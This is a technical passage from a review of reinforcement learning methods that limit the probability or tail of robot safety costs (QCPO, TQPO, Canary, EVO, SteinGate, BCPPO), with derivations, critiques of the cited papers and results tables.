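Under a Weibull distribution, the probability of a cost above x is exp(−(x/β)^α). The scale β stretches the distribution, and the shape α sets how fast the tail falls off. With α = 1 the distribution is exponential, and a smaller α gives a heavier tail. The u-quantile is β · (−ln(1−u))^(1/α), so the log-quantiles plotted against ln(−ln(1−u)) form a straight line. The networks set α and β for each state by fitting this line to the critic's eight values.

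The ratio of two fitted densities can be very large or very small, and Jung and colleagues found that it varied too much on real samples. They replaced it with 1 plus its logarithm and clipped the logarithm to between −0.5 and 0.5, so the weight always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. At the junction, the weights of 0 and 2 for the 0.9-quantile would become 0.5 and 1.5. The clipping keeps training stable but further weakens the link with the theory.

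The rule for λ does not depend on the critic, the Weibull fit or the weights. If these are inaccurate, the policy may change in the wrong direction or improve too slowly, but λ still rises as long as the measured quantile is over budget. But one round produces only 12 full episodes, so the 100 episodes used to estimate the quantile come from eight or nine successive policies, unless the program runs extra episodes for the estimate.

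### QCPO's assumptions and tasks with counted costs

The theory assumes that F is strictly increasing for all costs from 0 upwards and has a continuous derivative. In Safety Gym, C is a whole number, so F is a step function. Discounting makes its jumps much smaller, because the same number of unsafe steps can then give many different discounted costs. But an episode without unsafe steps still has a discounted cost of exactly 0, so F still jumps at 0. The cost also has a maximum, above which F is flat.

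The jump at 0 matters little for the episode as a whole, but it causes trouble in individual states. If more than 90% of episodes incur no cost, the 0.9-quantile is 0, the constraint holds, and λ falls towards zero. But even under a policy whose episodes often come near the budget, a robot close to the end of an episode or far from any hazard will usually incur no further cost. The quantile of the remaining cost is then 0, where there is no density. QCPO uses the Weibull density there instead, which near 0 tends to infinity if α is below 1 and to zero if α is above 1, so the clipping largely determines the weight in these states.

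The method also assumes that each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. DynamicEnv and GremlinEnv violate this assumption because every new goal appears at a random position. This is probably the least serious of the mismatches. Jung and colleagues need the assumption so that c̃ depends only on the state and the action, but the same rearrangement works if c̃ also depends on the next state, which the program observes anyway.

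The error bounds are also loose. The bound for a whole episode is σR/((1−σ)(1−γ)), where R limits the gap between a state's quantile and those of its successors, and σ measures how far F departs from a straight line over that range. With γ = 0.99, R = 5 and σ = 0.05, the bound is about 26, more than the budget of 15 in the experiments. The guarantee that each update improves the policy is weaker still because it divides by (1−γ)², so the case for QCPO rests on its experimental results.

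### QCPO and WCSAC on three tasks

On the three Safety Gym tasks described earlier, QCPO kept the violation probability close to its targets of 0.1 and 0.2, whereas the mean-constrained baseline went over budget in about 35% of episodes. Jung and colleagues also tried targets of 0.05 and 0.02 on two tasks, and QCPO reached them with more training.

They compared it with WCSAC, the CVaR algorithm, which learns the mean and variance of the cost and treats its distribution as Gaussian. A policy that truly met its CVaR limit would also have met the violation target. WCSAC met the target on SimpleButtonEnv but exceeded it on DynamicEnv, GremlinEnv, and a fourth task with randomly placed buttons.

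WCSAC is based on SAC and QCPO on PPO, so the comparison alone can't show that the Gaussian assumption was the problem. But when Jung and colleagues gave WCSAC a Weibull tail and changed nothing else, it met both targets on DynamicEnv.

On SimpleButtonEnv, where both QCPO and WCSAC satisfied the constraint, QCPO had the higher return. Jung and colleagues attribute this to QCPO using all the violations it is allowed, while a CVaR limit leaves some unused. The different base algorithms could also affect the returns, but the difference seems to favour WCSAC. On the task with random buttons, WCSAC had a higher return than even the mean-constrained PPO baseline, which Jung and colleagues attribute to SAC being a stronger algorithm than PPO.

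### TQPO: penalising episodes above a running quantile

Tilted Quantile Policy Optimization (TQPO), the algorithm of Li and colleagues, has no cost critic and no model of the tail. It keeps a running estimate of the quantile, qₖ, and after each batch moves it part of the way towards the quantile of that batch:

qₖ₊₁ = qₖ + α · (q̂ − qₖ).

If the current estimate is 40, the latest batch gives 20 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 38. The policy update then subtracts λ from the reward advantage in every episode whose cost exceeds qₖ, as in the gradient that omits the density.

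The paper prints this penalty with the wrong sign. Its formula for ∇q is correct, but the next step equates the gradient of F(q) with the gradient of E[1{C ≥ q}], when F(q) is E[1{C ≤ q}]. The error carries through to the policy gradient and the advantage, which both subtract λ from episodes at or below the quantile. In the two-route example, this would penalise the safe route and leave the risky one alone. The printed parameter update also adds the gradient of a loss instead of subtracting it. This second error does not cancel the first, because it also reverses the sign of the reward. The trained policies kept their violations near the target, which suggests the experiments used the correct sign. Anyone who works from the paper should penalise C > q, and anyone who uses the released code should check its sign first.

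Another problem with the printed definitions is that they take the quantile over the cost still to come from each sampled state, not over episode totals. If every episode builds up a cost of 20 at an even rate, the 0.9-quantile over states is 18, because the robot has already incurred part of the cost by the time it reaches most of them. A budget of 19 would then appear to be met even though every episode exceeds it. For a limit on whole episodes, both the quantile and the indicator should use the total cost C.

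TQPO updates the quantile estimate fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. The quantile estimate is then approximately up to date at each policy update, and the policy has approximately adapted to the current λ each time λ is updated. The proof of convergence requires the step sizes to shrink over time and the ratio of each slower one to the next faster one to tend to zero. Step sizes of k^(−0.6), k^(−0.8) and 1/k at the k-th update would meet these conditions. After 10,000 updates they are about 0.004, 0.0006 and 0.0001.

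The proof does not cover the algorithm that Li and colleagues ran. It uses the gradient of the full Lagrangian, which includes the density. It also assumes that the Lagrangian is strictly concave in the network's parameters, which is not true of neural networks in general. The tilted step sizes for λ, as printed, also do not shrink over time.

### The tilted update of λ

λ can rise much faster than it falls. With a budget of 15 and episodes of 1,000 steps that cost at most 1 each, the quantile can be up to 985 above the budget but never more than 15 below it. Early in training the policy is unsafe and λ shoots up. Once the policy complies, λ comes down slowly, and in the meantime the policy stays too cautious and earns little reward.

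Li and colleagues correct for this by using a different step size in each direction. Let G be the share of quantile estimates that are within budget, and δ a small constant. The step size is

- (G + δ)/(1 + δ) when the quantile is at or above the budget, and
- (1 − G + δ)/(1 + δ) when it is below.

Suppose δ = 0.1 and the quantile is 60 for the first five updates, which is 45 over budget. No estimate has been within budget yet, so G = 0 and the step size is 0.09. Each update raises λ by 0.09 · 45, or about 4, so λ is about 20 after five updates. The quantile then drops to 5. If a tenth of the estimates are within budget by then, the step size is 0.91, and λ falls by about 9 per update and reaches zero at the third. With a constant step size of 0.5, λ would have risen to 112 and taken 23 updates to return to zero.

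The tilt makes λ grow slowly while the policy is unsafe, so the robot has more episodes over budget before it learns to comply. These extra violations would matter on a real machine, though not in a simulator.

### How much of TQPO's advantage comes from the tilt

In their comparison described earlier, Li and colleagues also trained QCPO and TQPO. Their name for SimpleButtonEnv is SimpleEnv.

| Task | Target share of safe episodes | QCPO: return | QCPO: safe episodes | TQPO: return | TQPO: safe episodes |
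|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEnv | 90% | 8.6 | 92% | 16.1 | 89% |
| SimpleEnv | 95% | 2.1 | 97% | 14.2 | 95% |
| DynamicEnv | 90% | 10.0 | 91% | 14.4 | 90% |
| DynamicEnv | 95% | 3.5 | 97% | 12.5 | 94% |
| GremlinEnv | 90% | 0.3 | 92% | 0.8 | 90% |
| GremlinEnv | 95% | −1.4 | 94% | −0.7 | 93% |

TQPO had the higher return in all six cases and trained about 10% faster on average. Neither algorithm completed much of the task on GremlinEnv, where reaching a single goal earns a bonus of 1.

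Li and colleagues consider it an advantage of TQPO that its share of safe episodes is closer to the target. For a designer who needs at least the target share, QCPO looks better, since it reached the target in five of the six cases and TQPO in three. TQPO fell short by only one or two percentage points, so training with a slightly stricter target might fix this. The table also shows that a competing group replicated QCPO's main result.

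Li and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately, at the 95% target.

| Algorithm | SimpleEnv: return | SimpleEnv: safe episodes | DynamicEnv: return | DynamicEnv: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCPO | 2.1 | 97% | 3.5 | 97% |
| QCPO with tilt | 4.7 | 95% | 8.0 | 95% |
| TQPO without tilt | 10.3 | 96% | 5.3 | 95% |
| TQPO with constant tilt | 13.9 | 92% | 11.9 | 92% |
| TQPO | 14.2 | 95% | 12.5 | 94% |

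The tilt's share of the improvement depends on the task. On SimpleEnv, TQPO's return is 12.1 higher than QCPO's. Adding the tilt to QCPO raises the return by 2.6, and adding it to the rest of TQPO raises it by 3.9, so the tilt accounts for between a fifth and a third of the difference. On DynamicEnv, the difference is 9.0, and the tilt accounts for at least half of it, raising the return by 4.5 or 7.2 depending on the method it is added to. A designer who already uses QCPO could therefore gain a good deal by changing only the rule for λ.

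QCPO was too cautious at least partly because its multiplier λ fell too slowly after its early rise. Adding the tilt lowered its share of safe episodes from 97% to the target of 95% on both tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the caution to QCPO's biased approximation of the quantile, but QCPO updates λ from the costs of actual episodes.

The constant tilt used step sizes of 0.2 for increases in λ and 0.8 for decreases. λ can settle only where its increases and decreases cancel out, so the quantile's total excess over the budget must be four times its total shortfall. The quantile therefore stays above the budget on average, which would explain why only 92% of episodes were safe. TQPO's rule avoids such a fixed bias because its two step sizes become equal when half of the estimates are within budget.

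### Letting the policy see the cost so far

All these algorithms can produce a worse policy than necessary if the policy's input doesn't include the cost incurred so far. Suppose a robot passes two shortcuts in each episode. Each shortcut it takes brings a reward of 1 and a cost of either 20 or 0, with equal probability. The budget is 25 and ε is 0.1. The robot exceeds the budget only if it takes both shortcuts and each has a cost of 20.

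A robot that ignores its past cost can always take the first shortcut and take the second in 40% of episodes. Both shortcuts are then costly, which exceeds the budget, in 0.4 · ¼, or 10%, of episodes, and the mean return is 1.4. A robot that tracks its past cost can always take the first shortcut, then take the second every time the first was free and 40% of the time when the first was costly. It also exceeds the budget in 10% of episodes, but its mean return is 1.7. If no violations were allowed, the mean returns would be 1 and 1.5, respectively.

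With a limit on mean cost, the count would not matter here, because each shortcut adds 10 to the expected cost regardless of what happened before. Under a quantile constraint, the same extra cost is harmless in one episode but takes another over the cost threshold.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a class of policies on this idea in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*. Besides the state, the policy receives the *quantile level* of the cost so far, a number between 0 and 1 that shows where this cost falls in the distribution of costs the policy has usually accumulated by the time it reaches that state. A second, backward-looking distributional critic learns this distribution. Its formula is invertible, so the program can calculate the level from the actual cost.

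One study compared the two kinds of policy on a small ten-step task with a budget of 15, searching over the possible action probabilities. Its examples limit the mean, CVaR or maximum cost, not a quantile.

| Limit | Best return without the quantile level | Best return with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Average of the worst half (CVaR) | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| Average of the worst tenth (CVaR) | 9.40 | 13.93 |

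The extra input helps more when the limit on the tail is stricter. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of knowing the cost, though. Policies without this input had to use the same action probabilities on every visit to a state, so some of the gain may come from being able to vary them over time.

In another small task, the agent repeatedly chooses between an action whose reward and cost are both 10 and one whose reward and cost are both 5. With a limit on the worst tenth of episodes, the trained policy chose the higher-cost action less often as the quantile level rose. With a mean limit, the level hardly affected its choices.

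The results on larger tasks are mixed. On PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, with a budget of 25, the full algorithm of Yang and colleagues met every limit they set. For the worst tenth of episodes on CarGoal1, its average cost was 13, compared with 46 for WCSAC. But its return was lower than WCSAC's in all six comparisons and negative in five, so the policies were safe mainly because they did little of the task. The algorithm did better in a simulation of a drone flying past obstacles, where it had no violations and the highest return of the constrained algorithms. These experiments test the whole algorithm, including a conservative way of dividing the limit among states, so they don't isolate the effect of the extra input.

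For a quantile constraint, the remaining budget is a simpler input to the policy than the quantile level. The program can compute the budget exactly by subtraction, but it has to learn the level, and the meaning of a given level shifts whenever the policy changes. However, a policy that receives its remaining budget can also learn to stop limiting cost once the budget is gone.

Li and colleagues describe TQPO as choosing actions from the current state alone, and the sensor readings in these tasks do not include past cost. QCPO's network has a memory and receives the previous step's cost, so it could in principle learn to track the total cost so far. However, it trains on segments of 100 steps, while the budget applies to 1,000. If the running total were given as an input, the network would not have to learn to compute it.

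## Estimating the tail when violations are rare

With ε = 0.1, a batch of 100 episodes contains about ten from the relevant part of the tail. With ε = 0.02, it contains about two, and training has to rely on those two to estimate whether the policy meets the constraint and how to change it. Several recent algorithms also use the other 98 episodes, which reduces the estimate's variance but makes it depend on an assumption about the tail.

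### Why the training signal fades

Suppose each episode exceeds the budget with probability p, and the program estimates p by the share of violations among N episodes. The variance of this estimate is p(1−p)/N. It shrinks along with p, but p² shrinks faster, so what matters is the *relative variance*, the variance divided by the square of the quantity being estimated:

(p(1−p)/N)/p² = (1−p)/(pN), or about 1/(pN).

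With N = 100 episodes per batch and a true violation probability of p = 0.02, the standard deviation of the estimate is 70% of p. About 13% of batches contain no violations, and another 14% contain four or more, which makes the estimate at least twice p. Reducing the standard deviation to 10% of p would take 4,900 episodes per estimate. A policy that satisfies the constraint by a wide margin produces even fewer violations to learn from. At p = 0.005, about 60% of batches contain none.

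CVaR uses the size of the worst costs as well as their number, but only about εN episodes contribute to its estimate. Tangri and Calliess show that the estimate's relative variance scales as 1/(εN), which is 0.5 for N = 100 and ε = 0.02. The exact variance depends on the shape of the tail. For an exponential cost with the same N and ε, even with the quantile known exactly, the estimate of the average excess above it would have a relative variance of 0.99, so the error would be about as large as the excess.

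CVaR is the quantile plus this excess, and in the exponential case the error is only about a fifth of the total. The policy gradient has no fixed part like the quantile, and its relative variance is at least (1−ε)/(εN), or 0.49 here, for every policy. The same samples may therefore give a rough estimate of how bad the tail is but little indication of which actions to discourage.

### A constraint from Cantelli's inequality

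Canary, the algorithm that Tangri and Calliess built on CPO, replaces the tail with the mean and variance of the cost. Write m for the mean of C and s for its standard deviation. Cantelli's inequality limits how often C can lie at least t above its mean, for any t > 0:

P(C − m ≥ t) ≤ s²/(s² + t²).

It follows from Markov's inequality. For any a ≥ 0, if C − m ≥ t, then (C − m + a)² ≥ (t + a)². The mean of (C − m + a)² is s² + a², so the probability that C − m ≥ t is at most (s² + a²)/(t + a)². This bound is smallest at a = s²/t, where it equals the expression above.

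Setting t = d − m and requiring the bound to be at most ε gives s² ≤ ε(s² + (d − m)²), which rearranges to

(1/ε − 1) · s² ≤ (d − m)².

Canary also requires m ≤ d. Without that condition, a policy with a cost of 1,000 in every episode would pass, because its variance is zero. With it, the constraint becomes

m + s · √(1/ε − 1) ≤ d.

The budget must be at least three standard deviations above the mean for ε = 0.1, and seven for ε = 0.02. For a normal distribution, 1.3 and 2.1 would be enough. The ten episodes at the start of the report have a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 26.2, so the budget must be at least 97.5 for ε = 0.1. That is above their 0.9-quantile of 40, their CVaR of 90, and the cost of every episode. The required budget is this high because the inequality has to hold for all distributions with the same mean and variance, including much worse ones.

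In the two-route example, C has mean 100p and variance 10,000 · p(1−p), where p is again the probability of the risky route. For ε = 0.1 the constraint is

9 · 10,000 · p(1−p) ≤ (25 − 100p)²,

which, together with m ≤ d, permits the risky route in only 0.66% of episodes, for a mean return of 1.06. The CVaR limit permits 2.5% and the quantile constraint 10%.

The simpler rule E[C] ≤ εd also permits 2.5%, so using the variance gives a worse result here. Using the variance helps when costs are steady. For example, a policy with a cost of 20 in every episode satisfies Cantelli's condition but fails the εd rule. For an exponentially distributed cost, the mean can be at most 2.5 under the εd rule, 6.25 under Cantelli's condition, and 10.9 if the designer knows the distribution.

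### Turning the squared cost into a cost per step

A trust-region update needs quantities that are sums over steps. The mean cost is one, but the variance also involves E[C²], the *second moment*. To break C² into steps, let yₜ be the cost incurred before step t. The step's cost cₜ raises the running total from yₜ to yₜ + cₜ, and therefore raises its square by

(yₜ + cₜ)² − yₜ² = cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ.

If the program assigns this amount to each step, the amounts add up to C² by the end of the episode. For the robot among hazards, the first unsafe step counts as 1, the second as 3 and the third as 5, and 25 unsafe steps total 625. Since the amount depends on the running cost yₜ, Tangri and Calliess add yₜ to the state.

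Constraining the second moment of cost gives the robot a reason to keep limiting cost after it has gone over budget, which a quantile constraint alone does not. The second moment is the average of the squared cost, so the 101st unsafe step in an episode adds 201 to that episode's squared cost (101² − 100²).

The variance also has a less welcome effect. In the gradient of the constraint, an episode has the weight

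(1/ε − 1) · C² + 2(d − m/ε) · C.

If m is above εd, the second term is negative, and the weight is lowest at C = (m − εd)/(1−ε) instead of at zero. For d = 25, ε = 0.1 and m = 10, this minimum is at a cost of 8.3, so the constraint pushes up the cost of episodes below 8.3. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 or 20, each half the time, already stays within the budget of 25 in every episode, but its m + 3s is 40. If the zero-cost episodes cost 5 instead, m + 3s falls to 35, and the policy appears closer to compliance.

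### When few episodes have any cost

Every episode with a cost above zero helps to estimate the two moments. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of the constraint and its gradient scales as 1/(fN), where f is the share of such episodes, and does not depend on ε. For an exponential cost and N = 100 episodes, the error in the second moment is about 22%, whether ε is 0.1 or 0.001.

The advantage disappears when costs are sparse, meaning that f is no larger than ε. In the two-route example, only the risky route has a cost. If the policy takes that route at the permitted frequency of 0.66%, about half of all batches of 100 episodes contain no risky episode. The program then estimates both the mean and the variance as zero, so the policy appears to be well below the risk limit.

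Adding a small cost to every episode would not solve this, because the result also assumes that a few episodes do not dominate the moments. Suppose every episode has a cost of 1, except for one in a hundred with a cost of 101. Then f = 1, but nearly all of the second moment comes from the rare episodes, and the relative variance of its estimate is 0.97 for N = 100. Canary is therefore better suited to energy use, which builds up in every episode, than to rare accidents.

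### Canary's tests at ε = 0.02

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, with a budget of 150. PointGoal is a rebuilt version of PointGoal1 with a budget of 100. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid with a budget of 5.5, and each visit to an icy tile costs 1.

Each algorithm was trained with 30 random seeds, and a seed counted as safe if its average violation probability over the second half of training was at most 0.02. CPO limited the mean of a violation indicator. CPPO limited CVaR with a Lagrange multiplier, and CVaR-CPO limited it with a trust region and a distributional critic.

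| Algorithm | EcoAnt: safe seeds | EcoAnt: return | PointGoal: safe seeds | PointGoal: return | IcyLake: safe seeds | IcyLake: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 0% | 1,321 | 0% | 69.0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| CPO with indicator | 0% | 203 | 0% | 12.1 | 7% | 0.96 |
| CPPO | 3% | 48 | 47% | 7.3 | 0% | 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 0% | 123 | 87% | 6.4 | 53% | 0.93 |
| Canary | 100% | 81 | 87% | 4.0 | 87% | 0.67 |

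Canary was the only algorithm with a large majority of safe seeds on every task. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO tied with it and had a somewhat higher return, though the difference is within the statistical error. On the first two tasks, Canary kept only about 6% of the unconstrained return. Its violation probability on EcoAnt was 0.2%, a tenth of the allowed rate. In a separate test on IcyLake with several values of ε, violation rates settled between a quarter and a half of the target. A designer could therefore train with a looser ε and check the trained policy's violation rate.

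On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed ended up breaking the Cantelli constraint, so the method's guarantee did not apply. The budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, short of the seven that ε = 0.02 requires. At those distances, the inequality guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 2.6% and 3.8%, respectively. Most policies still met the target because their cost distributions were less extreme than the worst case the inequality allows for.

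Tangri and Calliess also prove a bound on how far one update can break the constraint. The bound ignores estimation errors and grows without limit as the discount factor for costs approaches 1. The experiments used undiscounted costs, which means a discount factor of 1.

### The error of a Gaussian tail

WCSAC, the CVaR algorithm discussed earlier, treats the cost as Gaussian, which makes the tail easy to calculate from the mean and variance. At the distances just given, the violation probability under a Gaussian would be around 10⁻⁹ on EcoAnt and 10⁻⁷ on PointGoal. Tangri and Calliess measured rates about 2 million and 30,000 times higher, respectively.

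The Gaussian model's error is large in the far tail but can be negligible at a moderate ε. If the cost is exponential and the designer places the budget at the Gaussian 0.9-quantile, the true violation probability is 10.2%, close to the intended 10%. At the Gaussian 0.98-quantile it is 4.7% instead of 2%, and at the 0.999-quantile it is 1.7% instead of 0.1%. A Gaussian model that passes a check at ε = 0.1 may therefore be badly wrong at the smaller ε the designer needs.

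### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory provides a family of tail shapes for this kind of extrapolation. For a wide class of distributions, the excess over a threshold u approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution* once u is high enough:

P(C > u + x | C > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β stretches the tail, and the shape ξ determines how quickly it falls off. As ξ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative one gives a tail with a maximum. If a share k of episodes exceeds u, then

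q(1−ε) ≈ u + (β/ξ) · ((k/ε)^ξ − 1).

Suppose 20% of episodes have a cost above 20, and β = 10. The 0.98-quantile is then about 63 if ξ = 0.5, and about 43 if ξ is close to zero. In a batch of 100 episodes, about 20 can be used to fit this curve, while only about two lie beyond the quantile. But the estimate depends heavily on ξ, which is hard to determine from 20 costs. The probability of a cost above 100 is 0.8% with ξ = 0.5 and 0.007% with ξ near zero. QCPO's Weibull fit extrapolates in a similar way.

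Gao and colleagues use the generalized Pareto distribution in Extreme Value policy Optimization (EVO), which also builds on CPO. They require the estimated quantile to be at most d, and they set the threshold u at the mean cost. The limit in their algorithm is therefore

E[C] + tail excess ≤ d,

where the tail excess is the second term of the quantile formula. The theory calls for a high threshold, but the mean usually lies in the middle of the distribution. Gao and colleagues found that the generalized Pareto curve generally fitted better than a Gaussian, but they warn of poor fits when extreme and ordinary costs lie close together.

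Within one update, EVO fixes the tail excess at the value from its latest fit, so only the mean changes with the policy. EVO therefore works like CPO with a budget of d minus the tail excess. Reducing the mean can make the tail worse, as in the earlier example of a car with two paths, where it favours the path with the longer tail.

#### Replaying extreme samples

EVO fits a second generalized Pareto distribution to the reward advantages. Each stored sample's priority is the sum of its quantile levels under the cost and reward fits, and EVO replays samples in proportion to this priority. Rare samples with a very high cost or reward therefore influence training more often.

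EVO also reuses samples from earlier policies to get more extreme costs for the fit. It multiplies each old cost by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This correction is valid for estimating a mean but not a tail. If a cost of 40 has become half as likely, its weight in the fit should halve, but EVO instead records a cost of 20.

#### What the theorems and experiments establish

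Gao and colleagues describe EVO as a zero-violation method, but their main theorem concerns the expected cost. By that theorem, the updated policy's mean cost stays within budget if the tail excess is large enough, but single episodes can still exceed the budget. In another theorem, they state that EVO estimates the quantile with less variance than ordinary quantile regression. They compare the two methods at equal sample sizes, but only costs above the threshold count as samples for EVO. For an exponentially distributed cost and ε = 0.02, the theorem's formulas imply that EVO's variance is 64% lower. If both methods start from the same episodes, the difference is about 4%.

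The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a budget of 25, six seeds and ten million steps. Gao and colleagues scored each algorithm by dividing its return by its violation rate plus a small constant, and scaled the scores for comparison between algorithms. EVO had the highest score on seven tasks. On PointGoal1 it scored 0.275, against 0.192 for Sauté RL and 0.175 for CPO. On the four velocity tasks, it was within 0.005 of the best other algorithm. The ratio can't show whether a higher score came from more reward or fewer violations. The tail fit took about eight seconds of a twelve-hour training run.

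### SteinGate: comparing costs with a safe reference

Chemingui and colleagues avoid fitting the tail. Their algorithm, SteinGate, checks whether the costs of recent episodes match a safe reference distribution. The designer specifies this distribution in advance, so the algorithm doesn't need an existing safe policy.

SteinGate divides costs by the budget and clips them at 1, so the value 1 represents every violation. Its reference distribution assigns one probability to exactly 0 and another to 1, and spreads the rest over the values between. By default, the values between follow a Beta(2,5) distribution, whose mean is 2/7 of the budget, or about 7 when d = 25.

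The discrepancy between the observed costs and the reference has three parts: any shortfall in zero-cost episodes, any surplus of violations, and any mismatch among the costs in between. SteinGate measures the last part with a *Stein discrepancy*. If x has density g, then f′(x) + f(x) · (log g)′(x) averages to zero for any suitable smooth function f. The further some choice of f can move this average from zero on the observed costs, the worse they fit g. The calculation needs only the costs and the slope of log g, which for Beta(2,5) is 1/x − 4/(1−x).

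SteinGate multiplies the discrepancy by a constant and adds the average risk under the reference, where risk is a smooth, increasing function of cost. The next policy update optimizes for reward if the total is within a set limit, and otherwise only reduces cost.

Chemingui and colleagues compared SteinGate with CPO and their own runs of EVO, using six seeds and a budget of 25. The table covers the last fifth of training, and the returns are averages over the episodes that stayed within budget.

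| Task | CPO: within budget | CPO: return | EVO: within budget | EVO: return | SteinGate: within budget | SteinGate: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8% | 19.2 | 98.8% | 3.7 | 98.7% | 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7% | 22.9 | 99.7% | 3.2 | 99.8% | 12.7 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5% | 47.2 | 99.0% | 44.3 | 99.2% | 46.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8% | 18.2 | 99.5% | 15.6 | 99.7% | 16.8 |

SteinGate and EVO had almost the same violation rates, but SteinGate's return was roughly three to four times as high on the two goal tasks. EVO's return on PointGoal1 was a fifth of CPO's, whereas Gao and colleagues had described the two as comparable. Chemingui and colleagues had to choose several settings that EVO's released code leaves unspecified, so their runs may understate EVO's performance.

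Small samples remain a problem even with the reference. On the goal tasks, each update used 16 episodes. If the true violation probability is 2%, 72% of such batches contain no violation, so their surplus of violations is zero. Intermediate costs can still show that the policy is drifting towards the budget. But when a batch has no violations and its average risk is below that of the reference, the program drops the bound and uses the batch average.

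The theoretical guarantee limits the average of the smooth risk function, not the violation probability. It also requires the constant that multiplies the discrepancy to exceed a threshold. This threshold grows without limit as a lower confidence bound on the discrepancy approaches zero. With 16 episodes and an error probability of δ = 0.05, computing the lower bound involves subtracting at least 0.77 from the measured discrepancy, to which excess violations can contribute at most 1. If a policy matches the reference, the lower bound is likely to be zero, in which case no finite constant is large enough.

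### BCPPO: disagreement between critics

A cost prediction may be uncertain because the outcome depends on chance or because the program has little data about the situation. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) addresses the uncertainty that comes from having little data. It trains five cost critics with different starting weights, each on a random 80% of the data in every update, and penalises actions on which the critics disagree. After training, it keeps only the policy.

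The penalty comes from Louis Bachelier's 1900 option-pricing formula, which gives the expected amount by which a normal variable exceeds a chosen level. Hou and colleagues set that level at the critics' mean prediction plus a fixed multiple of their standard deviation. The mean then cancels, so the penalty is the standard deviation times a constant, about 0.014 at their settings. The formula therefore only rescales the standard deviation and adds no information about the tail.

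They argue for this signal on the grounds that its variance does not grow with 1/ε, whereas the variance of a CVaR gradient can. But its bias is unknown, because disagreement between critics does not measure tail cost. In the earlier maze with a hidden guard, five well-trained critics would give nearly the same estimate of the short route's mean cost, so the penalty would be close to zero even though meeting the guard has a high cost.

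Disagreement among the critics responds to missing data. Hou and colleagues deleted one region of the training data and retrained the critics. Disagreement then identified that region better than when they removed the same amount of data without targeting the region. They state that the penalty is neither a tail probability nor a safety guarantee.

The experiments compared BCPPO with six other algorithms on five tasks, using five seeds for each algorithm on each task, which gave 175 policies. The cost was a small penalty for large actions plus an occasional spike when the sensor readings became large. Budgets and costs are averages per step. The table compares BCPPO with CPO and reports CVaR at ε = 0.05.

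| Task | Budget | BCPPO: return | BCPPO: CVaR | CPO: return | CPO: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal1 | 0.65 | 17.4 | 0.17 | 25.1 | 1.70 |
| Button1 | 0.65 | 15.3 | 0.25 | 20.4 | 1.46 |
| Push1 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 1.46 |
| Hopper | 0.016 | 773 | 0.013 | 2,341 | 0.015 |
| Ant | 3.4 | 1,287 | 0.16 | 4,574 | 0.75 |

No other algorithm had both a higher mean return and a lower mean CVaR than BCPPO on any task. On the three navigation tasks, BCPPO kept its mean CVaR within the budget, while CPO's was more than twice the budget. On Hopper and Ant, CPO's mean CVaR was also within budget and its return was at least three times BCPPO's, so a designer with those budgets would prefer CPO. CPPO nearly matched BCPPO's return on Goal1, with a CVaR of 0.05.

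Each policy's CVaR is an uncertain estimate because it is the largest cost in just 20 test episodes. By this estimate, 18 of the 175 policies met the limit on mean cost but had a CVaR above the budget.

It is also unclear how much the disagreement penalty contributed. When Hou and colleagues removed it in shorter runs, CVaR rose on Push1 and Hopper, but on Button1 the main change was a lower return. Removing a safeguard from the controller for the mean had a more consistent effect. The controller adds up past errors, and BCPPO stops this sum from growing while the multiplier λ is at its upper or lower limit. Without that safeguard, average CVaR rose on all three tasks, including from 0.41 to 0.67 on Button1.

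The penalty also acts only while λ is above zero, because λ multiplies both the predicted cost and the disagreement. When a policy's mean cost is well within budget, the penalty therefore does nothing to reduce its tail costs. On Ant, λ was positive in only 0.1% of the logged updates, so disagreement between the critics can explain little of BCPPO's low CVaR there.

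## Testing whether a trained policy meets its violation limit

Hou and colleagues tested each of their trained policies on 20 episodes. A policy that stays within budget in all 20 could still have a violation probability as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A designer who has to keep the violation probability below a limit ε needs a longer test, and can calculate its length in advance.

### Two meanings of "with high probability"

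The claim that a robot stays within budget "with high probability" is ambiguous. It may mean that an episode exceeds the budget with probability at most ε, or that the test evidence is strong, because results this good would be unlikely if the stated limit were false. The confidence level, 1−δ, describes the strength of that evidence. A complete claim gives both ε and 1−δ, as in "with 95% confidence, at most 10% of episodes exceed the budget".

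How safe a policy is and how strong the evidence about it is are separate questions. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran a PPO-Lagrangian policy for 10,000 episodes on Safety-Gymnasium's Ant velocity task, with a budget of 100. The policy went over budget in 79.7% of the episodes. This gives at least 90% confidence that the true rate was no more than 80.6%, but the policy is still unsafe. A policy with a true violation probability of 1% is fairly safe, but ten episodes without a violation show only that the probability is at most 26%, at 95% confidence.

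The confidence level is also not the probability that a policy is safe once it has passed. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) proves that its tests accept an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. Suppose a company tests 100 policies for ε = 0.1, and 90 of them have a violation probability just above 10%, while the other ten have a violation probability of 1%. In the shortest valid test, derived below, about four of the unsafe policies and seven or eight of the safe ones pass on average. More than a third of the policies that pass are then unsafe, even though each unsafe policy had at most a probability δ of passing.

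In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) make the same point about their own guarantee, which limits the probability of issuing a false certificate: when certificates are rare, a larger share of them can be false. The certificate covers a set of training episodes, at most a quarter of which may be over budget. They report the cost of a policy trained to imitate those episodes, but do not guarantee it.

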